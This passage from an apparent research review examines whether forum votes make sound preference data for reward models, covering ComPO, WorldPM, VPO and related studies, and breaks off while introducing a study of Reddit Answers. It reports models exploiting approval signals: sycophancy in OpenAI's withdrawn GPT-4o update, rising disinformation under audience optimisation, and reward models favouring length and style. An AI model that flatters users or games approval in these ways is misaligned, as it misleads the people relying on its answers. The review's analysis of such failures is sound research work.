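Suppose an answer passes the floor if its average response is above zero. On the 70–30 board with λ = 0.5, an answer for the majority's view passes if its quality is above −0.2, while an answer for the minority's view needs a quality above 0.2. If quality ranges evenly from −1 to 1, the answers that pass have an average quality of 0.4 on the majority's side and 0.6 on the minority's. These are the values for B and A in the first example, where B won. The minority answers that pass are therefore better on average, but the labels mark a typical one as worse than a typical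 majority answer.

The floor prevents some mistakes, because a good answer with a very negative score can't enter the dataset as "rejected". It can't enter as "preferred" either, so the reward model gets no evidence about it.

Stanford also suggests training only on pairs in which one score is at least twice the other, because these give a stronger signal. This should remove many narrow leads that came from chance or herding, but it helps less with the effect of agreement. In the example with A and B, the labels are wrong whenever λ is above 0.25, but B's average response is at least double A's only when λ is 2/3 or more. The filter would drop the milder errors and keep those where agreement had the most influence.

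About 11% of SHP's pairs come from the subreddit r/changemyview, where many questions are contested. Top-level replies there must challenge the poster's view, and SHP uses only top-level comments, so both answers in a pair argue against the same opinion. If readers care only about which side an answer takes, λa is the same for both answers and cancels out, leaving only the difference in quality. A reward model also can't learn from these pairs to contradict users, since both answers do.

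Whether readers agree with a reply matters again when two replies challenge the poster for different reasons. If someone argues that voting should be compulsory, one reply may object that the state has no right to force anyone to vote, and another that fines would hurt the poor. Readers' politics will influence which objection they upvote. The rule also excludes top-level replies that simply support the poster, so the pairs include no examples where the best answer is that the poster is right.

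Posters on the board also award a delta (Δ) to a comment that changes their mind, which may be a more useful signal than votes. A delta comes from someone who started out disagreeing, so it is harder to explain as a reward for agreement. It is still one person's judgement, and some people are more likely to give one than others. The LessWrong post *how to not earn a delta change my view* describes research on the board which found that people who set out their original view in more detail were more likely to award a delta. SHP doesn't record deltas.

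### ComPO: telling the model whose votes it is learning from

If the problem comes from mixing communities with different preferences, one remedy is to tell the model which community voted. Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) tested this in *COMPO* by putting the subreddit's name before each question. They called the method community preference optimization (ComPO).

They built a dataset of about 1.37 million training pairs from 187 subreddits on finance, science, history, politics, and gender and sexuality. Within each subject, they looked for communities that discuss similar things but have different values or norms. They adopted SHP's rule that the preferred comment must be the later one, required its score to be at least twice the other comment's, and used no more than five pairs from any one thread.

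First, they trained reward models with and without the subreddit's name and tested how often each gave the higher reward to the comment with more votes. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to write answers. They trained it to imitate preferred comments, and then trained it on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't need a separate reward model. GPT-4 compared the answers and predicted which would get more upvotes in the subreddit. In the table, a win rate of 50% would mean the two versions did equally well.

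| Subject | Reward accuracy without name | Reward accuracy with name | Win rate of ComPO over DPO without name | Win rate of ComPO with a random name over ComPO with the right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 65.7% | 66.0% | 56.7% | 47.8% |
| Science | 66.1% | 66.2% | 55.6% | 44.2% |
| History | 64.1% | 65.2% | 62.3% | 43.8% |
| Politics | 63.4% | 64.2% | 59.7% | 41.2% |
| Gender and sexuality | 63.3% | 64.5% | 55.0% | 46.1% |

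Including the subreddit's name improved the reward models by at most 1.2 percentage points. One likely reason is that a model can often infer the subreddit from the way people write their questions. Kumar and colleagues found that ComPO had less of an advantage when a classifier could guess the subreddit from the question. A model can therefore still learn a community's opinions without being given its name.

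The name made a clearer difference to the written answers, and the wrong name did the most harm in politics. Human judges also preferred ComPO, choosing its answers 46.5% of the time and those of the model without names 37.1% of the time. The rest were ties. On r/Conservative, the figures were 50.6% and 27.6%. The judges covered eight subreddits with about 30 questions each, and they agreed with one another only modestly. Judges who didn't belong to a community had to browse its subreddit first.

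These results are good evidence that ComPO's answers fit a community better, but not that they are better in any other sense. Both GPT-4 and the human judges were predicting upvotes, and Kumar and colleagues told the human judges to treat factual errors as minor. In one example, a user on r/Conservative asks for a news source that is right about 90% of the time. The model without names recommends CNN, the *New York Times* and the BBC, among others. ComPO recommends *Reason*, *National Review*, Bloomberg and Fox News, and all the judges preferred its answer, though neither answer gives any evidence that its sources are accurate.

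One objection to ComPO is that it learns each community's opinions more faithfully without isolating quality. The formula for divided voters supports this objection. Suppose two equally large boards hold opposite views, with a 90–10 split on each, and λ is 0.5. On the board that favours B's conclusion, the average responses are 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. On the other board, they are 1.0 for A and 0.0 for B. If a developer could add up the votes from both boards, A would win because of its higher quality. If each board instead provides a separate label, a model trained without the boards' names gets one win for each answer and learns a tie. A model given the names learns to prefer B on one board and A on the other, so on both boards it reproduces the effect of voters agreeing with an answer's conclusion.

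The objection is weaker when communities differ in what they need. A person on r/povertyfinance may need different advice from a person with a middle income, and members of r/AskHistorians expect detailed answers with sources, which r/History doesn't require. Knowing the community can then help a model serve the asker, which is part of quality. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues more broadly for personalisation, on the grounds that no way of combining conflicting preferences is neutral. A user whose tastes in formality, detail and style all differ from the majority's gets a model that is wrong on all three. This is a strong argument for personalising style, but it doesn't justify giving two communities different accounts of what the evidence on waiting periods shows.

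ComPO also leaves the fourth premise untested inside each community. Reddit doesn't release individual votes, so Kumar and colleagues had to treat every subreddit as if its members had the same preferences. They acknowledge that this may overlook differences within a community, and warn that such models could reinforce echo chambers and marginalise members who disagree with the majority. A developer could also score the same answer under the names of several subreddits that usually disagree. If it scored well under all of them, it would be less likely to have done so because readers agreed with it, but Kumar and colleagues didn't test this.

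## What reward models learn from votes

The fifth premise begins with the claim that a reward model trained on vote totals learns quality. This is a stronger claim than that the model can predict votes, because a model that had learned only a board's opinions could still predict that board's votes well. To test whether a model has learned quality, researchers need pairs of answers ranked by another standard, for example by running the code in them.

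Stanford trained a reward model called SteamSHP-XL on SHP and on helpfulness comparisons from Anthropic. It picked the preferred answer in 72.8% of test pairs, where guessing would get 50%. A version about a quarter of the size scored 72.0%. For a similar model trained on SHP, Stanford reports accuracies of 65% to 80% on individual subreddits. These models read the question and the comments but not when the comments were posted or where they appeared on the page, so a comment's wording must carry some information about its score. The accuracy figures don't show which features of the wording matter. Even a perfect judge of quality would score below 100%, because herding and exposure also determine some of the labels.

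### Three forums, tested by other standards

WorldPM provides the best evidence that reward models can learn quality from votes. Before choosing a forum, Wang and colleagues trained a separate copy of the same 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums, then tested the copies on five collections of ranked answers. None of the rankings came from forum votes. PPE-Human uses choices made by visitors to Chatbot Arena, who compare answers from two language models. PPE-Objective checks answers against known solutions. GPT-4 made most of the judgements in RMB, and people verified them. RewardBench and RM-Bench cover chat, safety, and reasoning or code, and include answers with planted flaws. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model ranked correctly.

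| Test | Stack Exchange | Stack Exchange, mathematics site only | Reddit | Quora | ArmoRM, an existing open reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE-Human | 62.8 | 62.9 | 55.1 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| PPE-Objective | 62.1 | 62.0 | 59.4 | 57.7 | 64.3 |
| RMB | 76.7 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 66.1 | 72.3 |
| RewardBench | 84.4 | 83.3 | 77.0 | 69.0 | 89.8 |
| RM-Bench | 72.5 | 75.0 | 60.7 | 60.9 | 75.4 |

The model trained on Stack Exchange votes beat those trained on the other two forums on every test, and beat ArmoRM on two of the five. Most surprisingly, a model trained only on votes on mathematical answers ranked responses in general conversation, code and safety about as well as one trained on the whole network. It must have learned to recognize qualities that also make other answers better, perhaps addressing the question and including every step, because mathematicians' opinions wouldn't help it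 rank answers on other subjects.

The comparison doesn't show why Stack Exchange votes are more useful. Users there are asked to vote on usefulness, but the site also has stricter moderation than the other forums and a different mix of subjects. Any of these could explain the gap.

Wang and colleagues then trained models of three sizes on up to 15 million Stack Exchange pairs and measured their loss on separate tests during training. Three tests measured how well the models detected flawed answers, such as answers with an inserted error or polished answers to the wrong question. On these tests, the loss fell as a power law for all three model sizes, so each doubling of the training data cut the loss by roughly the same proportion.

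The six tests with known solutions were harder. The smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) didn't improve on any of them. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on one coding test and on a test of following instructions, but got worse on more difficult material such as graduate-level science questions. The 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six. So votes contain information about correctness that a small model can't extract, which is a reason not to judge vote data by small experiments alone.

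In one case from Chatbot Arena, the vote-trained model WorldPM scored a correct answer above a false proof that the human judge had preferred. The task was to prove or disprove that if a divides b and c divides d, then a + c divides b + d. One answer claimed to prove the statement. The other disproved it by pointing out that 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 does not divide 13. WorldPM gave the false proof a reward of −1.84 and the counterexample 0.76, which in the Bradley-Terry model means a 93% chance that the counterexample is preferred. Wang and colleagues chose this example to make their point, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

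Training on votes also helped models that were later tuned on purpose-made comparisons. With about 7,000 comparisons, the largest model ranked 60.8% of RM-Bench's code pairs correctly if it started from an ordinary language model and 69.3% if it started from WorldPM. With 800,000, the figures were 72.2% and 73.5%, so votes helped most when better data was scarce. In reinforcement learning, a reward model that started from WorldPM raised a Qwen language model's score from 56.6 to 64.5 on an in-house coding test and from 70.3 to 71.4 on an in-house test of open questions. Both tests use another language model as judge.

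### Style and the subjective tests

In the third group of tests, judges chose which of two answers they preferred. The judges were Chatbot Arena visitors in one test, trained annotators in another and GPT-4 in the third. With more votes, the loss soon levelled off or even rose, and the 72-billion-parameter model did no better than the 7-billion-parameter one.

Wang and colleagues attribute much of this to style. They looked at length and at formatting such as headings, lists and bold type. Stack Exchange voters somewhat favour longer answers, and a model early in training exaggerates this tendency. At that stage it ranked 82% of pairs correctly when the preferred answer was longer, but only 57% when it was shorter. Further training improved accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer was preferred and left accuracy on the others about the same. The model thus came to depend less on length,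 but many of the people and models judging the subjective tests still rewarded longer answers.

To check this, the researchers fitted a combined score for each pair,

R = αD + βZ,

where D is the difference between the two rewards and Z the difference in style. The weights α and β are chosen to fit the judges' preferences as well as possible, so a judge's taste for long answers no longer counts against the reward model. With this adjustment, the largest model overtook the 7-billion-parameter one on the Chatbot Arena and annotator tests, though it stayed slightly behind on GPT-4's judgements.

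A second check supports the same conclusion. The researchers had WorldPM choose the best of 256 answers to each prompt and scored its choices on two automated evaluations. As training went on, it chose shorter answers. Its results on Arena Hard, which tells its judge to value concision, kept improving until about 10 million training pairs. On Alpaca Eval, which asks its judge only to pick the best output from a human perspective, the largest model's results peaked at 0.6 million pairs.

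Even after the adjustment for style, more training data didn't lower the loss on the subjective tests. Wang and colleagues call this an open question and suspect that forum voters and the judges differ in some preference besides style. They controlled only for length and formatting, and name emotional preferences and cultural tendencies among the influences they couldn't capture.

Agreement with an answer's conclusion could be one of these influences, but WorldPM didn't test it. If forum voters held different opinions from the judges, a model trained on more votes would move closer to the voters and further from the judges. Tests with known solutions wouldn't reveal this change, because people who know the answers agree on them. Together, these effects would produce the pattern WorldPM found. Agreement with conclusions is probably a minor cause here, since most of Stack Exchange's content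 is about programming and mathematics. But for the same reason, WorldPM's success is little evidence about votes on contested questions.

### Models that got worse after training on SHP

Reddit votes have worked much less well when developers use them to tune a language model directly. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) tuned three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Olmo, Llama and Qwen families, on several kinds of preference data. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred answers, then trained it on the pairs with DPO, as in the ComPO experiments. A language model judge compared each tuned model's answers to 2,048 prompts with reference answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data.

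Models tuned on HelpSteer3, in which annotators with written guidelines compare chatbot answers, kept improving as the data grew to 10,000 pairs. Models tuned on SHP levelled off or declined, and in all three model families they fell below the untuned model.

Banerjee and colleagues tried the usual remedies together. They kept only four subreddits with well-structured questions (on academia, baking, engineering and philosophy), required the preferred comment to have more than twice the other's score, and used one pair per post. This didn't close the gap in any of the families. They suggest three causes:

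1. Reddit scores reflect visibility, humour and community norms as well as helpfulness.
2. The preferred texts are forum comments, so a model that imitates them picks up a way of writing that the judge doesn't reward in a chatbot.
3. The models tuned on SHP varied most in the length of their answers, which may mean that the comments give them no consistent example to follow. Their average answer had 244 tokens (words or pieces of words), but half had 81 or fewer.

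Banerjee and colleagues think the fault lies in the preference signal itself, not the subject matter, because the remedies failed. But the remedies changed the topics and the score gaps, and every text was still a Reddit comment. One reply to the question about raspberries in SHP opens with "Pectinex, perhaps?" A model that imitates this will sound odd as a chatbot even if every vote for the reply was a sound judgement of its quality. The experiment therefore can't distinguish bad labels from a writing style that doesn't suit a chatbot.

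WorldPM, like Banerjee and colleagues' models, learned from text that people wrote for a forum, and it ranked chatbot answers well. Forum style is a smaller obstacle for a reward model like WorldPM because it only has to score answers, whereas Banerjee and colleagues' models had to write them.

Upvotes compare one human reply with another, and both are usually on topic, so they give a reward model little guidance on machine-written answers or on fluent answers to a different question. *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023) reports failures of a reward model trained on upvotes alone. The paper's guidelines for judging answers are more demanding than a vote. For instance, they define a thorough answer as one that considers several perspectives and the pros and cons.

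Wang and colleagues also tried to clean the Quora data by scoring each pair with an existing reward model and dropping the pairs it ranked differently from the votes. Training on the remaining pairs raised the RewardBench score from 69.0 to 85.4, slightly above the score for unfiltered Stack Exchange data. The remaining texts were still Quora answers, so their style can't explain the first model's lower score.

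Agreement with the existing reward model doesn't show that the remaining Quora votes were good. Even if every vote were a coin flip, keeping only the pairs where the vote agreed with that model would leave labels that match it perfectly, and a new model trained on them would learn to copy it. Wang and colleagues saw the reverse effect when they trained on the discarded pairs. The new model ranked as few as 16% of RewardBench pairs correctly, far worse than guessing. They concluded that filtering this way teaches a model the filter's preferences, and decided against it. On Stack Exchange data, the filtering raised the RewardBench result by only half a point.

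### Softer labels on the same comments

Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, kept SHP's comments and changed how confidently the model learned from the labels. Ordinary DPO treats every preferred comment as certain to be better. Cho and colleagues instead set the target probability from the two scores, v₁ and v₂:

P(first is better) = (v₁ + 1) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2).

Scores of 101 and 9 give a target of 0.91, while 15 and 14 give 0.52, so the model learns very little from the second pair. The added constants matter most when there are few votes. Scores of 2 and 1 give 0.60, but would give 0.67 without the constants.

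The starting models had already been tuned on a mixture of data including SHP. GPT-4 Turbo compared each newly trained model's answers with those of its starting model, on SHP's questions and on a separate set of instructions called AlpacaFarm. The table shows how often the newly trained version of LLaMA 7B won. A win rate below 50% means the training made the model worse.

| Training on SHP pairs | SHP questions | SHP questions, adjusted for length | AlpacaFarm | AlpacaFarm, adjusted for length |
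|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 42.1% | 28.0% | 32.7% | 24.2% |
| DPO that doubts every label by 30% | 48.4% | 38.0% | 52.1% | 45.2% |
| DPO with targets based on scores | 51.8% | 41.4% | 55.4% | 49.6% |

Ordinary DPO did serious damage, and softer labels on the same comments repaired much of it, so forum style can't be the whole cause in this experiment. Most of the improvement came without using the vote scores. On AlpacaFarm, treating every label as equally uncertain gained 19 points over ordinary DPO, and using the scores to decide which labels were less certain added about three more. The main fault seems to have been treating labels as certain, which lets DPO push the rewards of two answers apart without limit.

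After adjustment for length, none of the three versions of LLaMA beat its starting model, so training on the votes helped little even with softer labels. The smaller Pythia 2.8B did better. Trained with ordinary DPO on SHP, it won 52.9% of its comparisons on SHP questions and 55.9% on AlpacaFarm. So training on Reddit votes doesn't always make a model worse, and the result can depend on the model as well as the data.

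The formula also treats two scores as if each voter had chosen between the two comments. But forum voters can upvote both, or may have seen only one. If a comment has 101 points because it spent a day at the top of the page, the formula still counts its lead as strong evidence of quality.

### How much the vote margin matters

Wang and colleagues sorted Stack Exchange pairs by the difference in votes, trained a model on each group and found no group clearly better than the others. This seems to contradict Stanford's advice to keep only pairs in which one score is at least double the other.

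| Difference in votes | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Average of all five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 79.9 | 75.2 | 70.3 |
| 3–5 | 84.2 | 73.6 | 71.3 |
| 6–10 | 85.5 | 73.2 | 71.3 |
| 11 or more | 85.2 | 71.1 | 70.7 |

The narrowest margins did worst on RewardBench and best on RM-Bench, and the averages differ by only about a point.

Stanford compares votes by ratio and Wang and colleagues by difference, which explains part of the conflict. A pair of answers with 3 and 1 votes differs by only two votes but easily passes Stanford's test, while a pair with 40 and 30 votes differs by ten and fails it. Most Stack Exchange answers have fewer than 10 votes, so the group with the smallest differences probably includes many pairs that Stanford would keep.

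The two also measured different things. Stanford's advice is about predicting Reddit votes. On the cooking board, a model trained only on pairs with a ratio of at least 2 was better at predicting test pairs with ratios below 3.5. It also learned from no more than five pairs per post, which may explain some of the gain. Wang and colleagues measured how well a model ranked answers by standards other than votes. Random errors at narrow margins can average out in a large dataset, whereas keeping only pairs with wide margins may concentrate errors from early posting or herding.

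A ratio filter can let through pairs in which the less helpful reply has the higher score, as in an SHP example that Cho and colleagues print. Someone asks why the same shower water feels hotter on the body than on the head, or the other way round. The top reply, with 6,018 points, explains that skin senses heat flow rather than temperature. A reply with 21 points says that nerves are unevenly distributed and tells the reader to search for the "human homunculus". One with 9 points explains that hair absorbs some of the heat and holds on to cooler water. The 21-point reply has more than twice the score of the 9-point reply, so the pair passes the filter, and the model learns to prefer a reply that sends the reader to a search engine over one that tries to explain. Cho and colleagues suspect that engaging but less helpful replies like this one often do well on Reddit.

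A developer with plenty of Stack Exchange data therefore has little reason to discard pairs with narrow margins. With Reddit data, a ratio filter or softer targets may help a model predict votes and avoid overconfidence, but Banerjee and colleagues' result suggests that wider margins won't make SHP good training data for a chatbot.

### Transfer between topics

Stanford also warns that a model trained on one subreddit, such as one about cooking, will do poorly on an unrelated one, such as one about cars. Wang and colleagues found that the topic hardly mattered. They trained separate models on Stack Overflow, the mathematics site and the remaining Stack Exchange sites combined, which scored 83.3, 83.3 and 85.7 respectively on RewardBench. Giving more weight to Stack Overflow's rarer topics also made little difference.

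The Stanford researchers tested whether a model could predict another community's votes, which depend on everything that community rewards, including jokes, and on how far it tolerates short replies. Wang and colleagues tested whether training on one community's votes helped a model recognise good answers in general. Both findings can be true if votes reflect both general quality and local taste. Stack Exchange sites also share a layout, an instruction to voters and many rules, while each subreddit largely makes its own rules.

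Wang and colleagues go further and conclude that human preferences don't depend on the domain. Their experiment is too coarse to show this. The third group combined more than 170 sites, so if voters on the politics or religion sites behaved differently, the difference would not have shown up in the combined results. A model could also learn to favour one side of a contested question and still do well on tests of code, mathematics and general chat, because these tests rarely include such questions.

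### Votes on stories

Votes on stories can't be checked against correct answers, because fiction has none. *LitBench* (2025) uses stories from r/WritingPrompts, a subreddit with 18.9 million subscribers where people write fiction in response to short prompts and vote on the results. It trained reward models on story pairs from before 2023 and tested them on later stories, which the underlying language models were less likely to have seen. What a model learns from these votes may not carry over to factual answers, because story readers mostly want enjoyment, which is only a small part of what someone with a legal problem needs.

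Researchers have since begun to treat these votes as a standard. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses LitBench's 2,480 test comparisons to evaluate models that judge text. A high score on these comparisons shows that a model agrees with Reddit's voters, which is the weaker of the two claims about reward models.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, examined what a model learns from votes on the same subreddit. They measured predictions by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen successful text above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. A model trained on the stories and their votes reached 0.79, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The researchers then searched for features that predicted votes but were not part of a story's quality, such as traces of when it was posted. When they corrected for about 70 of these features, the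 AUC fell towards 0.73, so about a fifth of the model's advantage over guessing had come from them.

Spangher and colleagues also tried to predict the votes from written criteria. Language models looked at examples and proposed criteria, such as whether a story reads smoothly aloud or keeps up its tension, and another model scored each story on them. Each addition helped less, and even 144 criteria reached an AUC of only about 0.67. The team compared such results across 42 tasks in seven fields, from patents to jokes. Written criteria accounted for the smallest share of what a model could predict when the outcome came from community votes, and for the largest share when experts had selected the best works. For stories, they accounted for only 57% of the predictable part of readers' votes but, as far as could be measured, all of the predictable part of experts' lists of the best stories.

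The rest may be taste that readers share but can't easily put into words. When two people examined texts that the criteria had underrated, they often noticed clear writing, a twist or a new idea, all of which a developer would want a model to learn. However, Spangher and colleagues do not claim that this tacit knowledge explains the whole gap.

The results for the mathematics site show that acceptance can depend on more than correctness, even when answers can be checked. Automated checks of correctness predicted which answers askers accepted with an AUC of at most 0.55, while written criteria, including whether the argument was clear and every step justified, reached about 0.65. Most of the competing answers may have been correct, so correctness couldn't have separated them, and the automated checks may have missed errors that a mathematician would see. Acceptance is also one person's choice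 rather than a vote total. Even so, a reward model trained on these choices would predict them better by recognising clear explanations than by checking whether they were correct.

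## How models trained on approval answer contested questions

The fifth premise also requires the language model to learn quality from the reward model's scores, and not the voters' opinions. On a contested question, those opinions could reach a chatbot's users in three steps:

1. Most voters on a board share a view and upvote answers that support it, so these answers usually get the "preferred" label.
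2. The reward model learns to give such answers higher rewards.
3. Reinforcement learning or best-of-N selection makes high-scoring answers more common.

The last step can turn a slight majority into near unanimity. Under RLHF's usual limit on drift from the starting model, the ideal result of training follows a formula that Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) set out in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*:

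new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward).

β is larger when the limit is looser. Suppose a language model initially argues for and against waiting periods equally often, and the reward is about 2.2 points higher for the majority's side, as in the earlier example with a 52% majority and 1,001 voters per pair. If β is 1, the odds become e^2.2, or about 9 to 1, so the model takes the majority's side 90% of the time. If β is 2, it does so 99% of the time.

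Best-of-N selection can have an even stronger effect. If only one in ten of the language model's answers supports the majority's view, but those answers always score highest, the best of 64 will support that view 99.9% of the time.

These examples assume that the reward depends only on which side an answer takes. In practice it also depends on quality, and labels from boards with opposite politics may partly cancel out. But the reward model can also give a feature more weight than the voters did. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared reward models' choices with people's and found that the models often relied too heavily on superficial features that were more common in preferred answers.

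### What the answers would look like

A fair answer about waiting periods gives the best case for each side. If most voters dislike reading the other side's case, an answer that leaves it out will get more votes, and training on those votes should make a chatbot's answers more one-sided. This can be hard to notice, because an answer may mention both conclusions and contain only true sentences but still omit the minority's strongest argument.

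A model's stated confidence could also come to depend on a conclusion's popularity. Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan found that tentative wording tends to lower a Reddit post's score, so a model trained on votes might state popular conclusions firmly even when the evidence is weak. Researchers could test this by comparing the model's stated confidence with the strength of the evidence and with opinion polls.

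Forum votes encourage a model to conform to the crowd, while a chatbot's thumbs-up button encourages it to flatter the user. Forum voters are mostly bystanders, and they often reward a reply that tells the person asking that they are wrong. Chatbot feedback comes from the person who asked. If a supporter of waiting periods for gun purchases asks about them, a model that conforms to gun owners' votes will disagree, and one that flatters the user will agree.

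Researchers need separate tests for conformity and flattery. To measure conformity, they can train copies of one model on votes from different crowds and ask every copy the same neutral questions. To measure flattery, they can keep the model fixed and change what the user says about themselves.

### Two audiences and one starting model

The most direct test would use real votes from two boards with opposite politics. Very few experiments, if any, have trained a model on real forum votes and then measured its opinions. Kumar and colleagues came close with ComPO, whose answers changed with the subreddit's name, but they measured predicted upvotes rather than opinions.

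The experiment closest in design uses artificial voters. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, started with 500 multiple-choice survey questions that divided Democrats and Republicans. A language model wrote eight answers to each question, and artificial voters picked the best and worst. The researchers then used DPO to train two copies of the model, one with an audience of 90% Democrats and the other with 90% Republicans. They tested both copies on 160 new questions on which the parties differ.

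Each artificial Democrat preferred whichever available answer had the most support among real Democrats. If 55% of Democrats supported a policy and 45% opposed it, every artificial Democrat supported it. This simulates individual people poorly, but it resembles forum data, because a label based on a vote total also hides the minority view.

The two copies often gave different answers, and the differences matched the politics of their audiences. In all five training runs for each of three model families, the Democratic copy's answers were on average more popular with Democrats, relative to Republicans, than the Republican copy's were. If the direction were random, a family's five runs would all favour the expected side only about 3% of the time.

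In a separate experiment, Törnberg and colleagues tested for flattery. They trained one copy of each model on a balanced mix of both parties' preferences, in which every example included the user's party. They then asked each copy the same questions twice, once as a Democrat and once as a Republican. The table compares the two experiments.

| Model | Conformity: questions on which copies with different audiences disagreed | Flattery: questions on which one copy's answer changed with the user's party |
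|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% | 3–4% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% | 19–24% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% | inconsistent across prompt formats |

Qwen conformed most to its audience but hardly changed its answers to suit the user, while Mistral did the reverse. Testing only for flattery would have missed Qwen's larger problem. The flattery results come from a single training run per model, so they are less certain.

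The effect also spread to subjects outside the training data. When the researchers removed a whole policy area, such as economics and welfare, from training and tested the copies only on that area, Qwen's copies still disagreed on 34–40% of questions. Mistral's political shift carried over reliably only to economics and welfare. Leaving the most heated topics out of a vote dataset may not, therefore, keep a model's answers on them neutral.

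More votes from the same audience increased disagreement between the copies. In a test with a smaller Qwen model, they disagreed on 20.6% of questions with 10 artificial voters per training question and on 32.9% with 50. Mixing the audiences reduced disagreement from 31.9%, when each copy learned only from its own audience, to 3.8%, when both learned from the whole survey population. The 3.8% is also a rough estimate of how often two copies differ by chance, although each condition was run only once.

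The experiment used very one-sided audiences, questions chosen for their partisan gaps and strong training in order to make the effect visible, not to estimate its usual size. With lighter training, the copies disagreed on only 3–4% of questions. Multiple-choice answers also don't show whether a written answer would omit an argument. So the experiment is good evidence that an audience's politics can change a model's opinions, but not that training on a typical forum dataset would change them this much.

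### Competing for a simulated audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o mini simulated twenty people with different personal backgrounds, who chose between two texts at a time. El and Zou then trained each model to imitate the texts that the majority preferred. In a second version of the training, each model also learned to predict the simulated audience's comments.

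Training made the texts more popular with the simulated audience. After the second version of the training, Qwen's social media posts beat the untrained model's 57.5% of the time, and Llama's campaign statements won 54.9% of the time. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), but the researchers didn't test the other tasks with real people.

They then used GPT-4o to look for harmful content, and people checked how accurate GPT-4o was. The table gives the percentage of texts with each problem before and after the second version of the training.

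| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

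Nine of the ten figures rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The exception is Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell by more than a quarter. Most of the increases are small. With 1,024 products in the test and one pitch per product, Qwen's misrepresentation would have risen from about 9 pitches to 13, which could easily happen by chance. The increase in its social media disinformation, from about 17 posts to 49, is much harder to explain by chance.

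The paper's abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with a 22.3% increase in disinformation, but the figures come from different models, so this part of the trade-off is less neat than it looks. Llama made the 4.9% gain after the second version of the training. The increase in disinformation came from Qwen after the first version, when its vote share had risen by only 2.4 points.

Of the three tasks, writing campaign statements is the closest to answering a contested question. In one example, the untrained model calls a candidate a "defender of our Constitution", while the trained models describe the candidate as fighting the "radical progressive left's assault" on it. The simulated audience rewarded this sharper version even though El and Zou had picked its members for their variety and not for a shared political view. But voters expect a campaign statement to argue for one side, so the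 experiment doesn't show that the same training would make a chatbot give one-sided answers to neutral questions.

### Hearts and thumbs

Meta tested a reward based on real users' approval. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can put a heart, called a "love" reaction, on an answer, but do so for only about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million answers to predict which would get a heart. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model using this reward together with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

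The researchers compared three versions of the model on at least a million prompts each from real users. The weights were 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety in all three versions.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Average helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Optimising a model for people's approval can exaggerate patterns in that approval. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. After training with the highest weight on hearts, the model used "bye" about four times as often. It sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who hadn't finished. Both versions trained on hearts also ended their answers with a follow-up question about half as often.

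Training on hearts mostly gave the model a cheerful tone. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Han and colleagues also found that the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones and sometimes penalised justified refusals. They did not measure political opinions or agreement with users, so the experiment supports the last two steps from votes to behaviour but provides no direct evidence about contested questions.

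Flattery can get past a developer's checks. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

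Besides the thumbs-up clicks, the update included work on memory and fresher data, and OpenAI thinks several of these changes may have contributed to the flattery. It believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the clicks probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI published no measurements that separate the causes, so the episode is only suggestive evidence against thumbs-up data.

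OpenAI's tests did not catch the flattery before the release. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and trusted the users' response. If a model has learned to win approval by flattering people, asking another group whether they approve is unlikely to reveal the flattery.

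### Which comments Reddit's AI search repeats

Forum votes can also influence an AI system's answers without any reward training. Reddit Answers, Reddit's AI search tool, finds posts and comments and combines them into one response. For *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan turned real posts from 20 advice and support boards into 10,000 questions and asked the tool each one three times. They then compared the comments it used with others from the same threads.

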